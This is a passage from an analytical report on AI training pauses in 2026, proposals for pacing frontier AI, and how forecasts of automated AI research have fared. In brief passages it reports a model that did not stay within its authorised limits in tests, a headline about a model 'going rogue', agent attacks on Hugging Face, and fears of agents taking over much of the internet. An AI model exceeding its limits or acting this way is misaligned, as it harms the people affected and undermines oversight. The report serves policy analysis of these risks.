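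The GPT-6.1 decision affected a release rather than a training run. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Customers got its successor within seven weeks of the start of October, so the delay for them was short.

Anthropic's delay from November to January is the longest pause with a stated length, but Amodei says no incident caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) and better protection against theft of its model. The Hugging Face attack may still have influenced the decision, since he had cited it in September as a reason to slow down.

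### How much progress did the pauses cost?

At 15 ECI points a year, a complete stop would set the index back about 0.5 points if it lasted eleven days, 0.6 if it lasted two weeks, and 1.7 if it lasted six weeks. The typical error in a single model's score is about 2 points, so even the six-week delay would be hard to detect. A complete stop would have to last about three months to set the index back 4 points, which is twice the typical error.

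The real losses were probably smaller, because none of the pauses was a complete stop. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days. If half of its usual progress continued during them, it lost about 0.5 points. The loss could be larger if teams took time to return to their usual pace or the company permanently moved staff to other work. Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

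The public record shows no slowdown. The highest ECI score rose from 169 (GPT-6 Astra) on 3 September to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) on 9 November, a rate of about 27 points a year. Google released a well-received model, Gemini Neon, in the same month as Fable 5.2. But these releases are weak evidence of how the latest pauses affected development, since companies may have done much of the training beforehand. Anthropic's pretraining delay, for instance, can only affect models that come out in 2027.

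METR's findings are more useful because they cover unreleased models. METR judged that in October, after the summer pause, Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's own research, published in November, found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI's pauses were far too short to explain this difference. Even if it had made no progress during those 25 days, its average pace from July to October would have fallen by only a fifth.

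The pauses may have affected the companies' competitive positions more than the pace of development. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could knock a company out of first place while barely changing when somebody reaches a given capability.

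### Calls for a wider halt

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). They wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate stop. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

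In September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the general direction.

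Amodei hoped that slowing down would add a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. Even one year is almost nine times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. He has also rejected a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

Others do want a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna wants to stop AI that improves itself. In a statement Zvi quoted, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

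Paul Christiano, who defended gradual progress in the 2018 takeoff debate, joined them in November. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government would exist within a year without a slowdown. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

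President Trump was briefly open to further controls in July, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*. By mid-September he had rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He also said the only safeguard the country needed was a smart president.

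His administration has instead chosen voluntary measures. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps could reveal a dangerous model sooner, but they don't limit how fast companies may train new models.

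The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. A hotline could help the two governments coordinate a halt after a disaster, but by itself it gives neither a way to check that the other has stopped.

Congress may become more active in 2027. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But overriding a Trump veto of a bill to freeze AI development would take two thirds of each chamber. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

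### Proposals for pacing progress

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that US law should require companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and that regulators should be able to block training they judged too dangerous. Under the proposal, a company could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability levels until its safeguards had improved to match. A government agency would set those levels, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

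He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

A rough calculation shows why the length of the wait matters. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, each 3 ECI points better than the last, and each point makes its researchers 9% more productive, the high estimate based on Anthropic's staff survey. If researchers must wait 14 days to use each new model, their average productivity falls by about 5%. If they must wait 60 days, they are always one model behind and their productivity is about 23% lower. A rule like that could slow progress more than all the pauses of 2026 if it applied to every new model and companies obeyed it.

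OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first test would be whether a company can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress.

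OpenAI suggests perplexity as one such measure. It shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the word or part of a word that came next. If p is always one in eight, perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Unlike many benchmarks, perplexity does not depend on a list of questions that models eventually answer almost perfectly. But companies would have to use the same unseen text and count its words in the same way. More importantly, perplexity mainly tracks pretraining, so a limit based on it alone could have missed the speed-up that reasoning models brought in 2024. OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests, which would be essential.

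Enforcement is also a weak point in both proposals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that anyone can write a risk-assessment rule that a determined company couldn't get around. He adds that companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Would a worse incident bring a real freeze?

The mild response in 2026 doesn't show how governments would react to a disaster, because the attacks caused none of the visible harm that helped bring about halts in other industries. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thinks major laws or global cooperation are unlikely until there has been a major incident. Amodei fears that by some time between March and September 2027, a group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

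Governments may also find a freeze easier to impose next time. The 2026 incidents led companies to admit outside evaluators and agree to audits, and prompted draft laws that would let regulators block training. If even some of these measures are in place when a worse incident happens, officials will have people inside the companies and possibly the legal power to stop training, neither of which they had in July.

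Rivalry with China is the strongest reason to doubt that a freeze would last. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A US halt of 13 months, the median for temporary halts in other industries, could erase that lead. Zvi thinks the lead is larger and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports. Christiano argues that racing ahead does not protect the American lead if China can steal the most advanced models, but that a pause to improve security might.

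Secrecy makes a freeze less likely to start and harder to enforce. The public learned of the RubyGems attack only months after it happened, and people can't demand a halt over an incident they don't know about. Outsiders also can't easily check that a company has stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training or will see the new one. Tech Trenches still believes some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

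The sums invested also give companies and lenders a reason to resist a slowdown. A data-centre owner has to repay its loans whether or not its chips can train new models, though the chips could still earn money by running existing ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the company's six-week delay, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

The most prominent recent forecasts don't give a probability of a government moratorium. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume no deliberate slowdown in their forecasts. The nearest published figure comes from an MIT survey of 272 experts, reported by Semafor. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts saw a more than 10% chance before 2030 of a catastrophe, meaning a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage.

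A 10% chance of disaster over almost three and a half years is about 3% a year. In Csereklyei's list of nuclear accidents, 30% led to a major national halt. If the same share of these disasters did, each type of risk would carry about a 1% chance of a freeze each year. Adding up the 18 types would overstate the total because they overlap, and a disaster that develops slowly might never prompt a freeze. The survey therefore supports including a freeze in a forecast but doesn't provide a precise probability for it.

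### Catching up after a halt

A freeze on training may set the frontier back by less time than the freeze lasts. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear* (Leicht, 2024) describes how resources can build up while AI progress stalls, creating what researchers call an overhang. Chips get cheaper, companies add power supplies and more people learn the necessary skills. When progress resumes, developers can use all of these at once. Leicht was writing mainly about plateaus, but the same could happen during a freeze.

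The size of the catch-up depends on what people are still allowed to do. If the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that about 8 come from better algorithms and 7 from more computing power. The table applies this split to a one-year ban on training frontier models.

| What continues during the ban | Points recovered afterwards | Lasting shortfall |
|---|---|---|
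| Nothing | 0 | 15 |
| Data-centre construction | 7 | 8 |
| Construction and half of algorithm research | 11 | 4 |
| Construction and all algorithm research | 15 | 0 |

The split is uncertain, and under Ho and colleagues' range the shortfall in the second row would be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. Some algorithms also work only in very large training runs, so researchers could not find or test them during a ban. But existing AI systems could keep helping with research, which might make small-scale work more productive than before.

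Much of the recovery could arrive with the first large training run after the ban, perhaps within three months. In the third row, the index would gain 11 points of catch-up and almost 4 of ordinary progress in that time. A forecaster who fitted a line to those three months would estimate growth of nearly 60 points a year and might mistake the catch-up for a takeoff. The gains would slow again once developers had used up the overhang.

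Some people use this as an argument against a freeze, because society would have less time to adjust to each advance afterwards. Leicht adds that businesses may adopt more AI during a lull, so flaws in the next generation would affect more people at once. But in the table, the frontier is never further ahead than it would have been without the ban. Researchers also gain a year to study existing models, which Amodei calls a gold mine for safety research.

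A long freeze could shrink the overhang, because investors might stop paying for data centres they could not use for training. Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, since people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits. Investors who agreed with her would have a reason to keep funding data centres.

Anthropic's current delay allows some catch-up because its smaller research projects continue. Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Christiano's proposal would allow less catch-up because it would stop work on algorithms. Any recovery would then come mainly from the extra chips, as in the second row of the table.

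## How do forecasters fit the alternatives into one projection?

Some forecasters write a separate story for each course AI might take. Others ask people how likely each course is, or simulate thousands of courses and count how many reach a milestone by a given date. The method affects which breaks the projection includes. A freeze is the easiest to leave out, and the headline dates of the most discussed forecast of late 2026, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, don't account for one.

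### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios for testing their policies. The scenarios fall into three groups, according to how fast AI improves up to 2030.

| Progress by 2030 | AI compared with people | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Has slowed | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
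| Has continued | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Has taken off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

The two slow scenarios differ in how much AI disrupts society. Adoption is limited in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier many organisations adopt AI and security measures fail to contain many of the harms. Even after a marked slowdown, the office expects some gains, because companies would find new ways to build AI into their products. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, goes further by including a stall in its scenarios for 2030, alongside ones in which progress slows, continues or accelerates.

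None of the UK scenarios centres on a freeze. The office left out any action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change.

The office also doesn't say how likely each scenario is. Sarma and colleagues defend this kind of planning in their RAND study by comparing it with national defence, where planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. This approach is reasonable for deciding what to prepare for, but it doesn't help an official decide how much to spend on each possibility. Officials might also assume that the scenarios are equally likely, or that two slow scenarios out of five mean a 40% chance of slow progress.

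That would be a mistake because the office chose its first set, in 2023, for contrast rather than likelihood. It took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations, and kept the 13 that made sense. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also has five scenarios, each with two endings. The think tank reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. It then removed whole groups of combinations. For example, it considered an AI arms race between the United States and China implausible unless AI could automate AI research. Ruling out that pair of answers removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The think tank also left out some futures it did not consider unlikely, those with powerful open models and no large-scale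 misuse, because futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers.

These scenarios include a takeoff through the question of whether AI can make the whole research process at least three times faster. The longer list also had a more abrupt event, a leap from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, but the team left it out of the final nine questions. The scenarios can include a freeze through a binding agreement among at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, to restrict the most advanced models. The team also left out public backlash, which it treated as a possible cause of such an agreement. The scenarios therefore barely cover a sudden national halt after an accident.

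Unlike a single trend line, the think tank's Plateau scenario can include both a lasting plateau and a jump followed by a partial freeze. In the scenario, a shortage of data and money has nearly stopped progress by late 2026, and the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the computing power used for any earlier public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, the run succeeds, but a rival soon releases a similar model openly and hackers strip out its safeguards. After a wave of cyberattacks, the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models.

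The team finished its work in April 2025, and the plateau in its scenario did not arrive on time, since the ECI record rose to 174 in November 2026. A plateau could still come later. But if a scenario has no probability, forecasters can't lower it when events diverge from the scenario, so an outdated scenario can still look as plausible as the others in the set.

### Asking people for the probabilities

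Surveys can supply the missing probabilities. Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) how likely they thought slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were.

These three categories describe the speed of progress, not its cause. Someone who expects a freeze has to count it as slow progress, the same as a plateau, even though a freeze could end in a rapid catch-up. An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel gives rapid progress a 2% chance and the other half gives it 40%, the average is 21%, an estimate that nobody on the panel gave.

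According to Sarma and colleagues, the wording of a question can also move forecasts of the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. Even people in the same organisation who look at the same data often disagree widely. Few long-range AI forecasts have come due, so researchers can't yet tell whose probabilities to trust most.

AI systems might eventually provide the probabilities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did much worse on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?", the kind a policymaker would ask about a freeze.

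### From coding to automated research

The AI Futures Project began with a single detailed story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an intelligence explosion in 2027 with two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they keep racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were later.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers many more possible courses of AI progress. For each uncertain quantity, such as how fast the supply of chips will grow, the computer picks a value from a range, then calculates the course that follows. It repeats this many times with different values. The probability of reaching a milestone by a certain date is the share of runs that reach it by then. Data support some of the ranges, and the forecasters acknowledge that the rest are guesses.

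Each run must first reach an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire programming staff. The original model extends METR's time horizon until it reaches a length the forecaster considers sufficient. The model expresses this requirement as effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Slower growth in chips, money or staff delays the milestone, and AI's help with research brings it forward.

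However, nobody knows what time horizon a system would need to automate all coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other starting points, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help and an uplift of 2 means twice the speed. Their simplest version assumes that the gain above 1 keeps doubling at a fixed interval:

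months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Here U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and 5 for d. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

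| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The alternative values all come from evidence that Lifland and colleagues discuss. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The shorter doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. The required uplift of 32 comes from the full simulation.

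Today's uplift alone moves the date by 20 months, and it should be the easiest quantity for researchers to measure. The formula also has no plateau, because the doubling time never lengthens, although the full model does allow for slower growth.

Time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement also partly answers Naam's complaint that forecasts based on METR's horizons exaggerate what AI can do in real research. But it covers only coding, and the takeoff forecast depends on later stages of the model, which use the same equations whichever starting point the forecaster prefers.

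### What makes a run accelerate or fizzle?

Once AI has automated coding, the main obstacle in the model is research taste, which here means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A run reaches a superhuman AI researcher when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. This happens sooner if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, if its taste improves quickly, and if faster coding helps a lot before experiments run short of computing power.

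As in the economists' growth equation, what happens next depends on whether taste improves faster than research gets harder. If it does, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, the takeoff fades unless the company gets more chips. Both outcomes occur in the AI Futures Project's simulations. In some runs, AI goes from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others it gets there only after computing power grows further.

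In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a delay to their projection, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. An improvement to AI software now has to go through a training run before it can produce a better AI researcher.

A plateau can therefore appear in the model as slow growth in chips and money, or as a takeoff that fizzles. The stages don't include anything like the undiscovered learning algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects, which could cause a jump without years of gradually improving AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues also point out that nobody has independently validated the influential models in this field, which is a serious weakness when so many of the inputs are guesses.

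### Judgement outside the model

The forecasters adjust the model's results. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the model gave late 2030 as the median date for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and did not account separately for a shortage of data.

He adjusted the next stage in the opposite direction. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years, and he raised this to 60%, partly because AI might also automate chip design and production, which the model leaves out. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, intuitively expected an Automated Coder to arrive earlier than the model's forecast, but he mostly followed the model.

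Outsiders can't easily check whether a forecaster should adjust for unknown mistakes by two years or ten. But making no adjustment is also a judgement, because it assumes that whatever the model leaves out will cancel out. Lifland published the model's result beside his adjusted one, which at least lets readers see how much the adjustment changed the forecast.

The adjusted forecasts of August 2026 show where the three forecasters disagreed. The table gives the dates by which each saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an Automated Coder, assuming development went as fast as technically feasible.

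| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their early dates are only five months apart, but their late dates differ by 40 years. All three took the possibility of very fast progress seriously. They disagreed much more about the chance of a long delay, which the medians alone don't show.

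### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to bring their forecast dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer from the report that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. METR's figures give roughly the same result. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase to a 1.9-fold pace, AI alone raises the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72 times the historical level. At the ends of METR's plausible range, 1.3 and 3, the same share gives 1.24 and 2.6.

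Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity, because progress also depends on computing power. Under the earlier formula with σ = 1, research effort grows with the cube root of labour, so raising effort 1.7-fold on the same chips would take about five times as much labour.

To compare this pace with *AI 2027*, the group reproduced the old scenario's rough course in its newer model. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the reproduced course reaches a pace of 1.7 in about April 2027. If AI had already reached that pace in early November 2026, it was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of AI reaching it that early was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

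Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research gain from each ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
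| Staff estimates of their own productivity, extended | Mid-2028 |

The simulation gives the earliest date partly because it lets further automation speed up progress. In a typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. The dates became later when the group also required an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May, because in most of the surviving runs the pace had been rising faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

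A projection based on automation levels can depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through Anthropic's levels of 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-curve through the same two values passes 90% in January 2027. Neither curve shows whether AI could do the last few tasks, which may be the hardest.

After the forecasters weighed these results, their median dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from May to November 2027. Lifland's had previously been about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These figures assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

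There are good reasons to be more cautious. AI's 80% share, and therefore the 1.7, rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic removed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and takes the possibility of a very fast takeoff seriously, told readers that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The magazine also describes those who most fear such a takeoff as a small circle. Several of them changed their forecasts after reading the same report, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

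Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate also treats the estimate as correct. Suppose the chance of such a fast pace was 4% beforehand, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if the pace was real and 10% of the time if it was not. After the report, the chance would be 25%. The true figure could be much higher, because the old model may have been wrong to give only 4%. But if that model was badly wrong, the few runs that match the estimate may be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

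In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot, so plans should also work if the takeoff comes later. His estimate fits the public evidence better, because outsiders can't confirm the most important step in the group's calculation.

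### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The November forecast gives dates on the condition that companies and governments don't substantially slow development, so the possibility of a freeze doesn't affect the dates. This is a sensible way to issue a warning, because readers need to know what would happen if nobody acted. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post.

The condition is easy to overlook, though. The post's subtitle gives the 2027 date for an intelligence explosion without the condition. Anyone who repeats that date as an unconditional prediction is assuming that the group's call for a pause will fail.

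Conditional forecasts can also mislead in a subtler way. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them, AI would automate AI research by the end of 2027 if nobody intervened, and in the other 50 it would not. Fast progress frightens people, so they impose a long freeze in 30 of the fast futures but only five of the slow ones.

If nobody ever intervened, the chance of automated research by the end of 2027 would be 50%. But among the 65 futures in which no freeze happens, only 20 (31%) are fast. A simulation that contains no freeze gives the 50% figure, which is a causal estimate, used to work out what a freeze would change. The 31% is an ordinary conditional probability, which is what the price estimates in a prediction market that refunds all bets if the condition fails.

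To put the freeze back into the projection, a forecaster needs to know how likely a freeze is if AI approaches automated research. In this example, including the freeze lowers the 50% to 20%, because freezes are much more common in futures where AI is moving fast. Reducing the 50% by the overall 35% chance of a freeze would give about 33%, which is too high.

The condition is also vague. In August, the group assumed development "as fast as is technically feasible", which the pauses of 2026 arguably already violated. The November wording rules out only a "substantial" slowdown, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model counts as one.

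Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. For the November forecast, this could mean publishing separate dates for no pause, a six-week pause at one company, and a one-year pause in all countries. Officials could then see how much delay each pause would add, and critics could dispute the probability of a pause separately from the speed of AI research.

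## How have forecasts fared when the trend changed?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. Their worst errors came when a new model or method broke the trend, and they did much better when the trend held. Their forecasts of how widely people would use AI, or worry about it, have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

### Contests on test scores

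In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress they had expected to take nearly four years took less than one.

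They also expected a top score of 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but the record was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been accurate and the four results independent, there would have been only a 5% chance of two or more such misses. But the misses were not independent, because better language models raised both scores. The contest's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. On the other two benchmarks, which tested vision, one forecast was about 2 points too low and the other about 4 points too high.

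Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that a single model, Minerva, raised the MATH record from 7% to 50%. Its result came out on the day the forecasting question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high instead of far too low.

The forecasts for June 2023 could all take Minerva into account. Steinhardt made his own, and the results were near the middle of his ranges. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind, the platform that had run his contest, did well on MATH, but its MMLU forecast was again far too low.

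Many skilled forecasters did not foresee Minerva. In a tournament that began in June 2022, superforecasters at first gave a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. The record reached 69.6% in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants' answers to 38 questions. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that both groups underestimated AI performance on three language benchmarks, and that superforecasters did so by more.

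The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel of experts made a similar mistake. Their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The benchmark's problems change, so scores on later sets could be lower, but the forecasts will be judged against the best score. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

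### A year in which the trend held

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
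| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Reasoning models had appeared before the survey, so forecasters mainly had to judge how long the new pace would last. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were within 8 percentage points of the result, and a third, for RE-Bench, was almost exact. The revenue forecast was much worse, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting value. The more optimistic forecasters expected revenue to triple, which would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting value of $6.4 billion.

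People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did no better at forecasting benchmarks one year ahead than people who expected it later. A good one-year benchmark forecast is therefore poor evidence about who is right about takeoff.

### Slower than expected

Some uses of AI have spread more slowly than their developers hoped. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes weak demand for AI agents that browse the web and disappointing results from OpenAI's shopping tool at Walmart, while coding agents improved enormously. Naam likewise found that AI handles much shorter research tasks inside companies than benchmark trends imply. Forecasters seem to have had particular trouble predicting where people would find AI useful. They did not simply overestimate its usefulness, since revenue grew faster than expected.

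The Metaculus median for "weakly general AI", an early milestone on the way to AGI, also moved later between 2025 and July 2026. Such dates can move later without any bad news. Suppose a milestone that has not yet arrived always has a 10% chance of arriving within the next year. The median is then always about six and a half years away, so the date moves a year later with every year that passes without the milestone.

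Over longer periods, forecasts have moved much further the other way, toward earlier dates. Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines (Bio Anchors) put AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* argues that most of the report's premises held up, including steady growth in computing power, yet its date now looks about 20 years too late. Adding self-improvement to the model in 2023 moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. Leaving out a takeoff therefore explains at most about half of the apparent error, and AI had barely begun to improve itself when progress moved ahead of the forecast. AGI has not arrived, so the report's date is too late only by comparison with newer forecasts.

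### One group's reversals

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough to show how one group responds to changes in the trend. The table gives median dates from its 2025 and 2026 forecasts. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
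| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Before 2029 | About 2030 |
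| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

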